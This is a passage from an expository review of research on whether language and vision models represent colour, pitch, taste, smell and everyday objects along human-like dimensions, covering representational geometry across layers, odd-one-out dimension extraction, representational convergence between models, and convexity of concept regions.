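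Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-3 could extend a colour space from a few examples. Their prompts paired about 60 colour names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Most of the examples came from one part of the space, such as the reds, and GPT-3 then had to name colours from elsewhere. To rule out recall of memorised codes, they also rotated the whole space, so that "red" and "blue" had new codes but kept their relation to each other. The correct name was among GPT-3's top three answers 34% of the time with the true codes, 36% with rotated codes and 13% with randomly assigned ones. Smaller models did much worse. Patel and Pavlick concede that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may be enough for this task.

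In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate how similar two stimuli were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.89 for loudness, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.46. The models also rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, a result that comparing frequencies by size alone would not produce.

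These ratings are outputs, and a model could give them by recalling what people have written about octaves or the colour wheel. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations when asked to explain its ratings. The ratings also don't fully match people's. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models came closer to human ratings than smaller ones, but every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other.

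### Four domains, layer by layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked inside the models. They studied LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B, and gave each a short prompt for every stimulus:

- For colour, "The description of the color given as", followed by a hex code such as #9B081A.
- For pitch, "The description of sound of musical tone", followed by a frequency in hertz.
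- For taste, "The description of taste on tongue given by", followed by the name of a taste.
- For emotion, "Describe the person who is feeling", followed by an emotion word.

At every layer, they took the activation vector of the prompt's last token, computed cosine dissimilarities, and compared them with human data using RSA and Procrustes analysis. Marjieh and colleagues had compiled the human data for colour, pitch and taste. For emotion, they used a database in which people had rated English words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance.

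The human-like geometry was weak in the early layers, clearest in intermediate ones and usually weaker again towards the end. The domains differed in the details:

| Domain | Shape at its clearest | Course through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | a circle like the colour wheel | peaks in the early-middle layers, then fades; in Qwen it briefly recovers before fading again |
| Pitch | a smooth arc | forms in intermediate layers, then gradually deforms |
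| Taste | basic tastes and mixtures in roughly the human arrangement | appears early, then degrades quickly and unevenly |
| Emotion | a map of pleasantness and arousal | builds up gradually and stays fairly stable |

Singh and Chopra call the geometry transient, a description that fits colour, pitch and taste better than emotion. The emotion result is also the least surprising, because the human data are ratings of words.

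For taste, the maps aligned well but the rank correlation was lower than in the other domains, as in the example of the two rectangles. High map scores are also easier to get with few items. Marjieh and colleagues' taste data cover only ten flavours, and two random maps of ten points would score about 0.4 on average, because the procedure rotates and reflects the maps to get the best fit. The rank correlation is therefore a better guide to how closely the models match human taste.

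### How much of the geometry is in the prompt

A network that represented only the three numbers in a hex code would already have a colour wheel. The numbers, written in base 16, give the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), yellow is (255, 255, 0) and green is (0, 255, 0), and cyan, blue and magenta complete the circle of hues. The straight-line distance is 255 between neighbours such as red and yellow, 255√2 ≈ 361 between colours two steps apart, and 255√3 ≈ 442 between opposites such as red and cyan.

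Frequencies in hertz likewise put tones in order. The arc that Singh and Chopra describe could come from a general representation of numbers, unrelated to sound. Stronger evidence of human pitch would be similarity between tones an octave apart, for instance if the tone at 523 hertz were closer to the one at 262 hertz than to some of the tones in between.

The way a number is written can also affect the geometry of its representation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly, because it tokenizes each digit separately and these years share their last two digits.

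The taste prompts have a similar weakness. The ten flavours include sugar and its mixtures with salt, acid and quinine, and a prompt for "quinine-sugar" shares words with the prompts for both ingredients. This overlap could put a mixture near its ingredients before the model has done much processing, which might be why taste appears so early. The weak geometry in the first layers may also come partly from the prompts. Every pitch prompt ends in "Hz", so the last token's vector is the same for every tone until attention brings in the number.

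The models seem to do more than copy digits. Their continuations for #9B081A included "dark red" and "maroon", but also "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which are almost exactly the proportions the code specifies. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 sorted the same hex codes differently in English and Russian, which the digits alone cannot explain. In Russian, it used separate categories for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do.

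One could estimate how much the numbers contribute by adding a third dissimilarity matrix, computed from the codes themselves. Suppose the model's matrix correlates with people's at 0.7, and each of these correlates with the numerical one at 0.8. The correlation between model and people with the numbers held constant is then

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

In this example, whose figures are invented, most of an impressive match would have come from the prompt. Singh and Chopra report no such control. They could also have used colour words, as Abdou and colleagues did, or rotated codes like Patel and Pavlick's. Until someone runs such a control, the colour wheel in the middle layers is weak evidence that a model has learned how colours look to people.

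### Getting taste dimensions out of a model

A similarity map doesn't say which direction is sweetness. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, find the directions with descriptions of prototypes. They obtain a vector for "a very sweet food" and one for each food, and take the dot product

v(banana) · v(a very sweet food)

as the banana's sweetness. An obvious alternative is to use examples of sweet foods, but a direction based on a banana might capture yellowness instead.

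The method hardly worked on an unmodified model, because general descriptions and particular foods lay in different parts of the latent space. Kumar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on 123 properties, such as "long river". For each property, training pulled the description towards the average of seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and away from descriptions that didn't fit, such as "short river". They then tested the models on 590 foods that people had rated for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami. Llama3-8B's average score for ranking the foods rose from 53.5 to 72.4 out of 100. Its score for sweetness rose from 55.6 to 77.6, while its score for bitterness reached only 64.4.

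Since this training had little to do with taste, the model probably already contained most of the information about taste. But the researchers chose the six dimensions, and fine-tuning changed the latent space to make them readable. The improvement therefore shows that engineers can give a language model usable human dimensions with little effort, but not that the original model organised foods by them.

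### Geometry from word statistics

Text can contain the shape of a domain even if no sentence describes it. Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that, given this pattern, simple word embeddings such as those of word2vec place the months on a closed loop.

The four seasons show why. Let the strength of association be 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.2 between opposite ones. The main patterns in this table are:

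| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Strength (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The first pattern treats all the seasons alike. The next two serve as coordinates that place the seasons in order around a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). With more items, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues confirmed these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B. US states also followed the predicted pattern in two dimensions.

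The months still formed a circle when all co-occurrences between them were removed. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December", and "beach", which appears more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words were not. The geometry is therefore a property of a large part of the vocabulary rather than of the twelve month names.

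Karkada and colleagues suggest that their theory may extend to colour, though they did not test this. Abdou and colleagues' results give the suggestion some support. Vectors made only from co-occurrence counts reached a correlation of 0.17 with CIELab, and fastText's simple word embeddings reached 0.23, not far below BERT's 0.26.

A language model may have a human-like colour space simply because it learns from human writing. People write about things they see, so their text reflects how they see them, and a model learns some of this structure by learning which words go together. This would explain why language models have human-like domains, but it gives no reason to expect them in networks trained on no such text, such as the infrared fruit network.

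### Smell

Smell is harder because it lacks an agreed set of dimensions, and text may contain less information about it. Kumar, Kaur and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Odour Spaces*, note that smell relies on hundreds of receptors and that people disagree about how to describe odours. Molecules with similar structures can also smell quite different, so chemistry is not a reliable guide.

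In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict how a molecule smells from its structure. The network takes as input a graph with an entry for each atom and each bond. They trained it on about 5,000 molecules from perfume and flavour databases, labelled with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The layer before the output describes each molecule with 256 numbers, and they call this latent space the Principal Odor Map.

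To test the network, researchers trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate odours using 55 words, and gave them 400 molecules that were new to the network. They discarded 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too faint or the sample was contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's was. An older method, a random forest using standard chemical features, did so for 41%. The network is about as good as a typical trained person at predicting the panel's average rating, although it uses only the molecule's structure. It did worst on musk, a smell shared by at least five different classes of molecule.

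Lee and colleagues also collected 41 sets of three molecules in which the two with the most similar structures were not the two that smelled most alike. The network correctly predicted this mismatch in 50% of the sets and the random forest in 19%. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported a correlation of 0.73 between distances in the map and distances based on people's odour labels, against −0.12 for a map based on standard chemical features.

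The map resembles human judgments, as expected, because it was trained on human labels. More important for the domain requirement, people can use the map without knowing the quality dimensions of smell. A molecule's position along one direction corresponds to how well a word such as "floral" fits it, a length to the strength of its smell, and a distance to the similarity of two smells. People can therefore name directions in the map and make predictions with it, but they cannot check whether it decomposes into the human dimensions of smell, because nobody has a list of them.

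A defender of the requirement can reply that the network found a human domain before psychologists did. Some evidence supports this. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* describes a linear mapping from another odour network, DeepNose, that predicts positions in the Principal Odor Map with a correlation of 0.85. It also reports a common structure in many odour spaces built by different methods. If that structure has only a few dimensions, people may eventually learn to describe smells with them, as phoneticians learned to describe vowels with formants. Unlike colour spaces, however, the map does not yet predict the result of mixing two odours.

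### Domains in some layers, and domains without a known use

If a human-like colour space exists only in the middle layers, the later layers would count as uninterpretable under a strict version of the domain requirement. A milder version would require human domains in at least one layer. That would be enough for someone who wants to identify which colour the model is processing, but not for someone who wants to explain how the model then reaches its answer.

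The model may still retain the colour information in later layers, despite the decline in the match with people's judgments. Cosine dissimilarity depends on the whole activation vector. If later layers add a large component that helps to choose the next word and varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to colour, the match will fall even if the colour component is unchanged. A probe trained on the late layers could test whether the colour information is still there.

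These studies also don't test whether colour is separable from size, taste and all other domains, which is half of what makes it a domain. Singh and Chopra varied only one domain at a time, so their results concern only the arrangement within each domain. One could test separability with prompts about large and small objects in several colours, checking whether the colour circle stays the same when the size changes.

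The same prompts could also be used for an intervention like moving "Monday" to "Tuesday" on the circle of weekdays. If moving the activation for a large red box to the position for orange makes the model describe a large orange box, and random changes of the same size do not, then later layers use the colour space and treat it as separate from size. If the answer stays "red", the colour circle may be only a by-product of word statistics or of the digits in a hex code, and an explanation of the model's answers that relied on it would be wrong, even if the circle resembles the human colour wheel.

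## Whether vision models share human object dimensions

Psychologists have measured the few ways in which colours and tones vary. Everyday objects differ in many more ways, and nobody has a complete list of the dimensions people use to compare a lorry, a lizard and a strawberry. Researchers therefore infer these dimensions from people's choices. They can apply the same method to a network and check whether it gives the same dimensions.

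### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

In an odd-one-out task, a person or a model gets three items and picks the one least like the other two. Each item sets the context for comparing the other two. A fire engine probably goes with a lorry if the third item is a strawberry, but it may go with the strawberry if the third item is a snowball.

To turn choices into dimensions, researchers give every object a list of scores and adjust the scores until they predict the choices well. If yᵢ is the list for object i, the predicted probability that i and j are the most alike, which makes k the odd one out, is

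exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ)].

Suppose the lorry scores 1.5 on a vehicle dimension, the fire engine scores 1.5 on vehicle and 1 on red, and the strawberry scores 1.5 on food and 1 on red. The dot product is 2.25 for the lorry and the fire engine, 1 for the fire engine and the strawberry, and 0 for the lorry and the strawberry. The strawberry is the odd one out with probability 9.49 / (9.49 + 2.72 + 1) ≈ 72%, and the lorry with probability 21%.

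Researchers add two constraints: no score may be negative, and most scores should be zero. Without them, the choices could not determine the dimensions, just as unlabelled images could not separate size from colour, because the blends (vehicle + food)/√2 and (vehicle − food)/√2 would give the same dot products as the original dimensions. But the strawberry would score about −1.06 on the second blend, which the first constraint forbids, and the lorry would need two nonzero scores instead of one, which the second discourages. The method therefore finds separate properties partly because researchers impose these constraints.

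The resulting dimensions do not yet form domains in Gärdenfors's sense. Some, such as redness, are close to ordinary quality dimensions, but others, such as "animal-related", are more like graded categories. The method also doesn't test which dimensions are integral and which are separable.

### People and VGG-16

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to people and to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The human data were 4.7 million choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, they used 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object. They simulated 20 million choices from the 4,096 activations in the layer before the output. For each triplet of photographs, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations, treated the pair with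 the highest value as the most similar, and counted the third photograph as the odd one out. The network's dimensions therefore describe its activations rather than answers to a question.

The method produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The human dimensions accounted for about 83% of the variance in human similarities, and the network's dimensions for about 84% of the variance in its own. Some of the network's dimensions were semantic, such as those for food and technology. Others were visual, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic".

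Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic or mixed, without knowing which dimensions came from people and which from VGG-16. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. The raters could not classify five human dimensions and six of the network's.

This difference alone does not count against the domain requirement, because colour and shape are human domains. A network that relies more on roundness than people do may still use a human dimension.

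The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, but the match between individual dimensions is more relevant. When Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with its closest counterpart in the network, a few pairs reached correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. The overall agreement depended on many dimensions rather than a few well-matched ones, since it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in human similarities that the network could explain.

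### An animal dimension that includes cages

Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unshared. Mahner and colleagues looked for the images responsible for such gaps. On one closely matched pair of animal-related dimensions, people's scores were consistently high for animals, while the network's scores were very low for some animals and high for some non-animals, including cages and mesh. Similarly, in a pair related to string, the network's dimension also covered objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

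Only the comparison with people revealed the problem with the cages. Three other checks had made the network's dimensions look sound: heat maps highlighted relevant parts of the photographs, images generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its label, and edits to colour, shape or background mostly changed the scores as expected.

The network's dimension differs from the human concept of an animal, but that doesn't make it impossible to understand. Someone who knows about the cages and mesh can predict its scores better than someone who relies on the word "animal", so discovering this mismatch with human dimensions improved the interpretation. A full description would have to say what the cages have in common with the animals, which the study does not establish.

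### The same choice for different reasons

A network can also agree with a person's choice while relying on a different dimension. Mahner and colleagues measured each dimension's influence by removing one at a time and recording how much the predicted probability of the choice changed. In the example of the lorry, fire engine and strawberry, removing the vehicle dimension lowers the strawberry's probability of being the odd one out from 72% to 21%. Removing redness raises it only to 83%, so the vehicle dimension matters most to the choice.

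A network with a "boxy" dimension in place of "vehicle" could give exactly the same probabilities. The difference would appear in the choice of the odd one out among a lorry, a refrigerator and a bicycle. A person who groups vehicles would pick the refrigerator, and a network that groups boxy things would pick the bicycle.

Across 10 million triplets, people's choices depended most on semantic dimensions, while VGG-16's depended most on visual and mixed ones. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on very different dimensions. Agreement on choices is therefore weak evidence that a network meets the domain requirement, because it doesn't show which dimensions the network used.

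VGG-16 is an old network, from 2014, but an earlier version of the paper, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), also gives results for ResNet50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. These four matched people about as well as VGG-16 did. All five networks favoured visual properties, though CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, did so less. They also had fewer interpretable dimensions than people, and uninterpretable dimensions influenced their choices more, accounting for 8.02% of the variance in VGG-16's scores and 3.83% in people's. Within VGG-16, the visual bias was strongest in the early layers and weakest just before the output.

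### Language models and the same objects

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million choices from each of two models on the same triplets people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5, which accepts only text, received the objects' names and short definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

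Du and colleagues used a similar method with the same two constraints and kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in an earlier human list.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |
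| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions needed for a typical object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The models often divided things more finely than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for livestock and wild animals. Gemini merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects. Neither model had the dimensions for red, white and black that people had. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from definitions, because a definition of a toilet does not mention that the one in the photograph is white. But Gemini lacked these color dimensions even though it had the photographs.

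Du and colleagues count 38 dimensions as common to people and both models, but they require a correlation of only 0.2, which means that two matched dimensions may share just 4% of their variance. By this standard, the network's animal dimension, which also includes cages, would easily count as human. The stricter threshold of 0.4 still requires only 16% shared variance.

These dimensions also describe the models' answers, which may differ from their internal representations. Du and colleagues could check this with Qwen2-VL, an open model, by comparing similarities based on its choices with similarities based on activations in the part that processes images. The correlation was only 0.38, and the choices matched people much better than the activations did (0.70 against 0.42). The language part of the model may add human-like structure after the image part has finished. Whatever the cause,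 inferring the image part's dimensions from the model's choices would make them seem more human-like than they are.

### Retraining vision models to match people

How well a vision model matches people's similarity judgments seems to depend more on its training objective than on its size. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on this match, while training data and objective had a much larger effect. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, networks trained to match a language model's vectors fitted people's judgments better than networks trained to assign category labels, even though both had the same architecture, training images and random starting weights.

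It is also possible to train for similarity directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began with SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They left the model itself unchanged and learned a map from each of its activation vectors x to a new vector

x′ = Wx + b,

choosing W and b so that the new vectors predicted people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, when the most that people's own consistency allows is 66.67%. Such a map can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in x, but it can't add information that x lacks. SigLIP must therefore have already contained much of the information behind human similarity, in the wrong proportions.

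The researchers then used the mapped model to label 10 million triplets of new photographs, and retrained several other vision models to reproduce those labels. To test the retrained models, they asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of triplet.

| Images in the triplet | Models before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
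| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model's score can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other, because the model is scored against the majority answer and individuals often depart from it. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%.

Retraining improved results most on triplets from broad categories, where the weakest model had started barely above chance. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later multimodal model than the one Du and colleagues tested, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

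Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when the models had to learn new classes from one labelled image per class. On a set of photographs chosen because they mislead networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that human categories capture regularities that help with other tasks. But the original models already classified photographs well, so they did not need human-like similarities for that. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured similarity judgments and accuracy, but did not test whether people could explain a retrained model more easily.

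### Whether networks converge

Retraining also made the vision models more similar to one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks become more alike even without human judgments, because they all model the same world. Networks with different data, objectives and kinds of input would then converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows that real things cast on a cave wall.

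"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that large models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. It measures agreement between two models by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both, computing the share they have in common, and averaging this share over all items. For example, if a beagle's two nearest neighbours are a spaniel and a fox in one model, and a spaniel and a kennel in the other, the overlap for the beagle is ½.

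Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. But they concede that different sensors, such as infrared and ordinary cameras, may carry different information, which could prevent full convergence.

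*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent agreement comes from the size of the models. Scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once, are above zero even for unrelated vectors, and they rise when the vectors have more entries relative to the number of items. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so the best match between any two layers tends to be higher by chance. The number of entries affects neighbour overlap much less. With 1,024 items and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023), however many entries their vectors have.

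To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and found a threshold τ that chance scores rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.36. Both corrected scores are about 0.22, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

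They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

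The evidence against global convergence is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the highest score over all layers can remove a trend that may be real. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the corrected trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

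*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models agree at both local and global scales, but much less on exact distances. Its global measure uses spanning trees, which connect all the items by the shortest possible set of links. Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links the models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little evidence of global agreement.

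If a model's space and the human one agree globally, on every distance, one can be rotated, shifted and, if necessary, reflected to match the other exactly. A colour domain or a convex region in one then has an exact counterpart in the other. Local agreement, on nearest neighbours only, guarantees much less. For example, eleven fruits could be arranged in a row by size, from 0 to 10, and the row bent into a C. If the gap at the opening is wide enough, every fruit keeps its two nearest neighbours, but the smallest fruit can now be closer to the largest than to the middle one. Size is then no longer a straight dimension, but someone who compared only neighbours would miss the change.

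### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that vision networks share. The more than 200,000 dimensions they analysed were principal components, the independent patterns of variation in each layer's activations. For each one, they tested how well other networks' activations could predict it, and called the median result its universality. They also tested how well it could be predicted from the brain activity of eight people looking at the same 872 photographs.

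The comparisons covered networks that differed only in their random starting weights, networks with different architectures, and networks trained on different tasks. Each time, most dimensions had little in common with other networks or with the brain, but a small group had a lot in common with both. The correlation between a dimension's universality (how much it has in common with other networks) and its similarity to the brain was between 0.61 and 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after controlling for universal dimensions' tendency to vary the most. Reducing a network to its five or ten most universal dimensions hardly affected its overall similarity to the brain.

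In networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions near the output grouped images by content, such as people, sports, animals and food, while the 100 least universal showed no such pattern. But counting dimensions exaggerates how much the networks differ from humans, because many principal components account for very little variation and some may have no effect on the output.

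Other work also shows that a network's details depend on chance. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small network from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate. In the last layer, the distances between the centres of the ten categories shared 88% of their variance across copies, but the distances between individual images shared only 44%. A researcher who worked out how one copy arranged its images could not assume that another copy arranged them the same way.

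Chen and Bonner caution that universality is relative to a set of networks. If researchers trained every network in a set to count red pixels, the red-pixel count would be universal in that set but would have little in common with the brain. Untrained networks also share dimensions, mostly for simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness, but these are much less similar to the brain than those shared by trained networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues, against the Platonic hypothesis, that convergence between models does not by itself show that they represent a single underlying reality.

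Agreement between networks therefore does not show that they agree with people. The five networks in Mahner and colleagues' comparison all relied more on visual properties than people did. Similarity to brain activity does not show agreement with people either, because a pattern in the visual cortex need not correspond to a dimension that people use to compare objects.

If networks converged on human dimensions, they would meet the domain requirement without any special design. It would then be hard to test whether they need to meet it, because few networks would lack human domains. If networks converged on dimensions that people lack, none would be interpretable under the requirement. But people would have only one new set of dimensions to learn, and what they learned from one network would apply to the rest. Interpretation would be harder if each network had its own dimensions, because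 researchers would have to start again with each one, even if every dimension were simple.

Chen and Bonner's measure could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could choose universal and idiosyncratic dimensions that have equally large effects on a network's output, show people images that score high and low on each, and ask them to predict the scores of new images. If people did equally well on dimensions with low similarity to the brain, then a dimension would not have to match human vision for people to predict its scores. They might still be unable to name those dimensions or explain how the network computes them.

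## Whether convex regions go with human-like similarity

Odd-one-out choices can show whether a network compares objects as people do, but not whether its concepts are convex. A network could have either property without the other. For example, it might represent apples, lemons and cars in three separate convex regions but still treat an apple as more like a red car than like a lemon. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark and their colleagues have measured both properties in the same vision models, so one can check how often they occur together.

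### Two measures of convexity

Researchers only ever have a sample of the infinitely many points in a latent space, so in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) treat convexity as a matter of degree and score it from 0 to 100%. They label the points with the classes that the network itself assigns. Their pretrained networks have learned general patterns from unlabelled data and do not assign classes yet, so the researchers add an output layer, train only that layer to predict the classes, and use its predictions as labels in all the earlier layers too.

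Euclidean convexity concerns the straight line between two activations:

1. Pick two inputs that the network puts in the same class, and record their activation vectors at the layer of interest.
2. Compute ten equally spaced points on the line between the two vectors.
3. Feed each point into the rest of the network, as if the layer had produced it, and note the resulting class.
4. Take the share of points that stay in the original class, and average this share over many pairs.

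If the network classifies eight of the ten points between two ripe kiwis as "ripe", that pair scores 80%. The points are blends that real inputs may never produce.

Graph convexity uses only real inputs:

1. Link each input's activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Pick two inputs in the same class and find the shortest path between them along these links.
3. Leaving out the two ends, take the share of inputs on the path that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 100%, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
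4. Average over many pairs.

Suppose five kiwis, A to E, lie in a row, with links only between neighbours. The network calls C unripe and the other four ripe. The six pairs of ripe kiwis score as follows:

| Pair | Kiwis in between | Share that are ripe |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | none | 1 |
| D, E | none | 1 |
| A, E | B, C, D | 2/3 |
| A, D | B, C | 1/2 |
| B, E | C, D | 1/2 |
| B, D | C | 0 |

The average is 3.67/6, so "ripe" has a graph convexity of about 61%. If C were ripe too, the score would be 100%.

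The two measures can disagree. If the members of a class lie along a C-shaped curve, the paths between them can follow the curve and stay in the class, while a straight line between the tips crosses the gap. Conversely, a class can fill a region with straight edges but have its members in two distant clumps, so that the shortest path between them runs through a different class. Across the classes Tětková and colleagues studied, the two scores correlated at 0.57.

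### Results for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues applied both measures to five networks, before and after fine-tuning them to recognise particular classes. They also computed graph convexity with randomly assigned labels to find the score expected by chance. The last column of this table gives the share of the variation in recall after fine-tuning that graph convexity before fine-tuning accounts for. Recall is the share of a class's members that the network recognises. The column comes from the *Supplementary Materials* to the final version of the study, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025.

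| Data | Classes | Graph convexity with random labels | Variation in later recall accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 kinds of object | 0.13% | 7% |
| Speech | 10 spoken digits | 9.15% | 1% |
| Text | 20 newsgroup topics | 5.13% | 12% |
| Movement, from wrist sensors | 4 levels of activity | 25.05% | 69% |
| Blood-cell images | 8 types of cell | 12.74% | 18% |

The real classes scored well above these baselines in every network, and fine-tuning generally raised the scores. In the last layer of the blood-cell network, for instance, it raised graph convexity from 78.4% to 98.9%. Scores for different kinds of data are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of classes and examples per class.

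Random labels set a low baseline, because with four classes assigned at random, about one in four inputs on any path belongs to the right class. Any grouping whose members the network places close together will score higher, whether or not a person would recognise it as a concept.

The researchers also tested whether convex concepts are easier to learn. In the preprint, the correlation between a class's convexity before fine-tuning and its recall afterwards was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for only 5–6% of the variation. When the final version pooled all five kinds of data, graph convexity accounted for 27%. But this figure combines scores that are not comparable, so differences between the data sets may explain part of it.

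The 69% for movement is based on only four classes. The 1% for speech is not strong evidence against the idea, because the fine-tuned network identified 99.89% of the digits correctly, which left almost no variation to predict. The 1,000 photograph classes give the most reliable estimate, and the relationship there is real but weak. Convexity still predicted accuracy better than three estimates of intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a class's activations vary.

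### Why the last layer is always convex

In the last layer, Euclidean convexity is 100% for any set of classes. The output layer computes a score for each class k from the activation vector h,

aₖ(h) = wₖ · h + bₖ,

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Every class has the same denominator, and exp(a) rises with a, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. As with the weighted sum of infrared readings, the scores at a point between x and y are a weighted average of the scores at x and y. If class k has the highest score at both, it also has the highest score at every point between them. For example, suppose the scores for ripe, unripe and overripe are 5, 3 and 1 for one kiwi and 4, 1 and 3 for another. Halfway between them, the scores are 4.5, 2 and 2, so ripe still has the highest score.

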